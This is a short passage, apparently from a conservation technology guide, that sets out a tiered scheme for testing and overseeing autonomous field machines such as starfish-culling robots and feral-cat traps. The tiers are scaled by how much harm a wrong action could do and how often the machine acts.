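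It would also be wasteful to test every machine equally thoroughly. Hawkins and colleagues recommend more independent testing for more critical classifiers. The same idea can apply to the whole programme of tests, in a scheme such as this:

| Harm from a wrong action | Example | Before it acts alone | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wastes a reviewer's time | Starfish survey sled | Error counts from sites left out of training | Occasional audits |
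| Wastes material | Coral-dropping boat | Short field trial | Regular random audits |
| Kills or damages a common organism | Starfish robot | Shadow trial on several new reefs, then a period with human approval | Review of every action, limited doses, a stop rule |
| May kill a protected animal or injure a person | Feral-cat trap | Independent tests, a photo-only phase at every site and a second safeguard | The same, but stop after one serious error |

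The category depends on the place as well as the machine. A starfish robot belongs in the last row if it works on a reef with a rare coral that it could mistake for its target. The number of actions also matters. A sprayer that treats a million plants a season can do more total damage than a trap that fires twice a month, even if each of the sprayer's mistakes is minor. Managers should multiply the harm per mistake by the expected number of mistakes before choosing a row.
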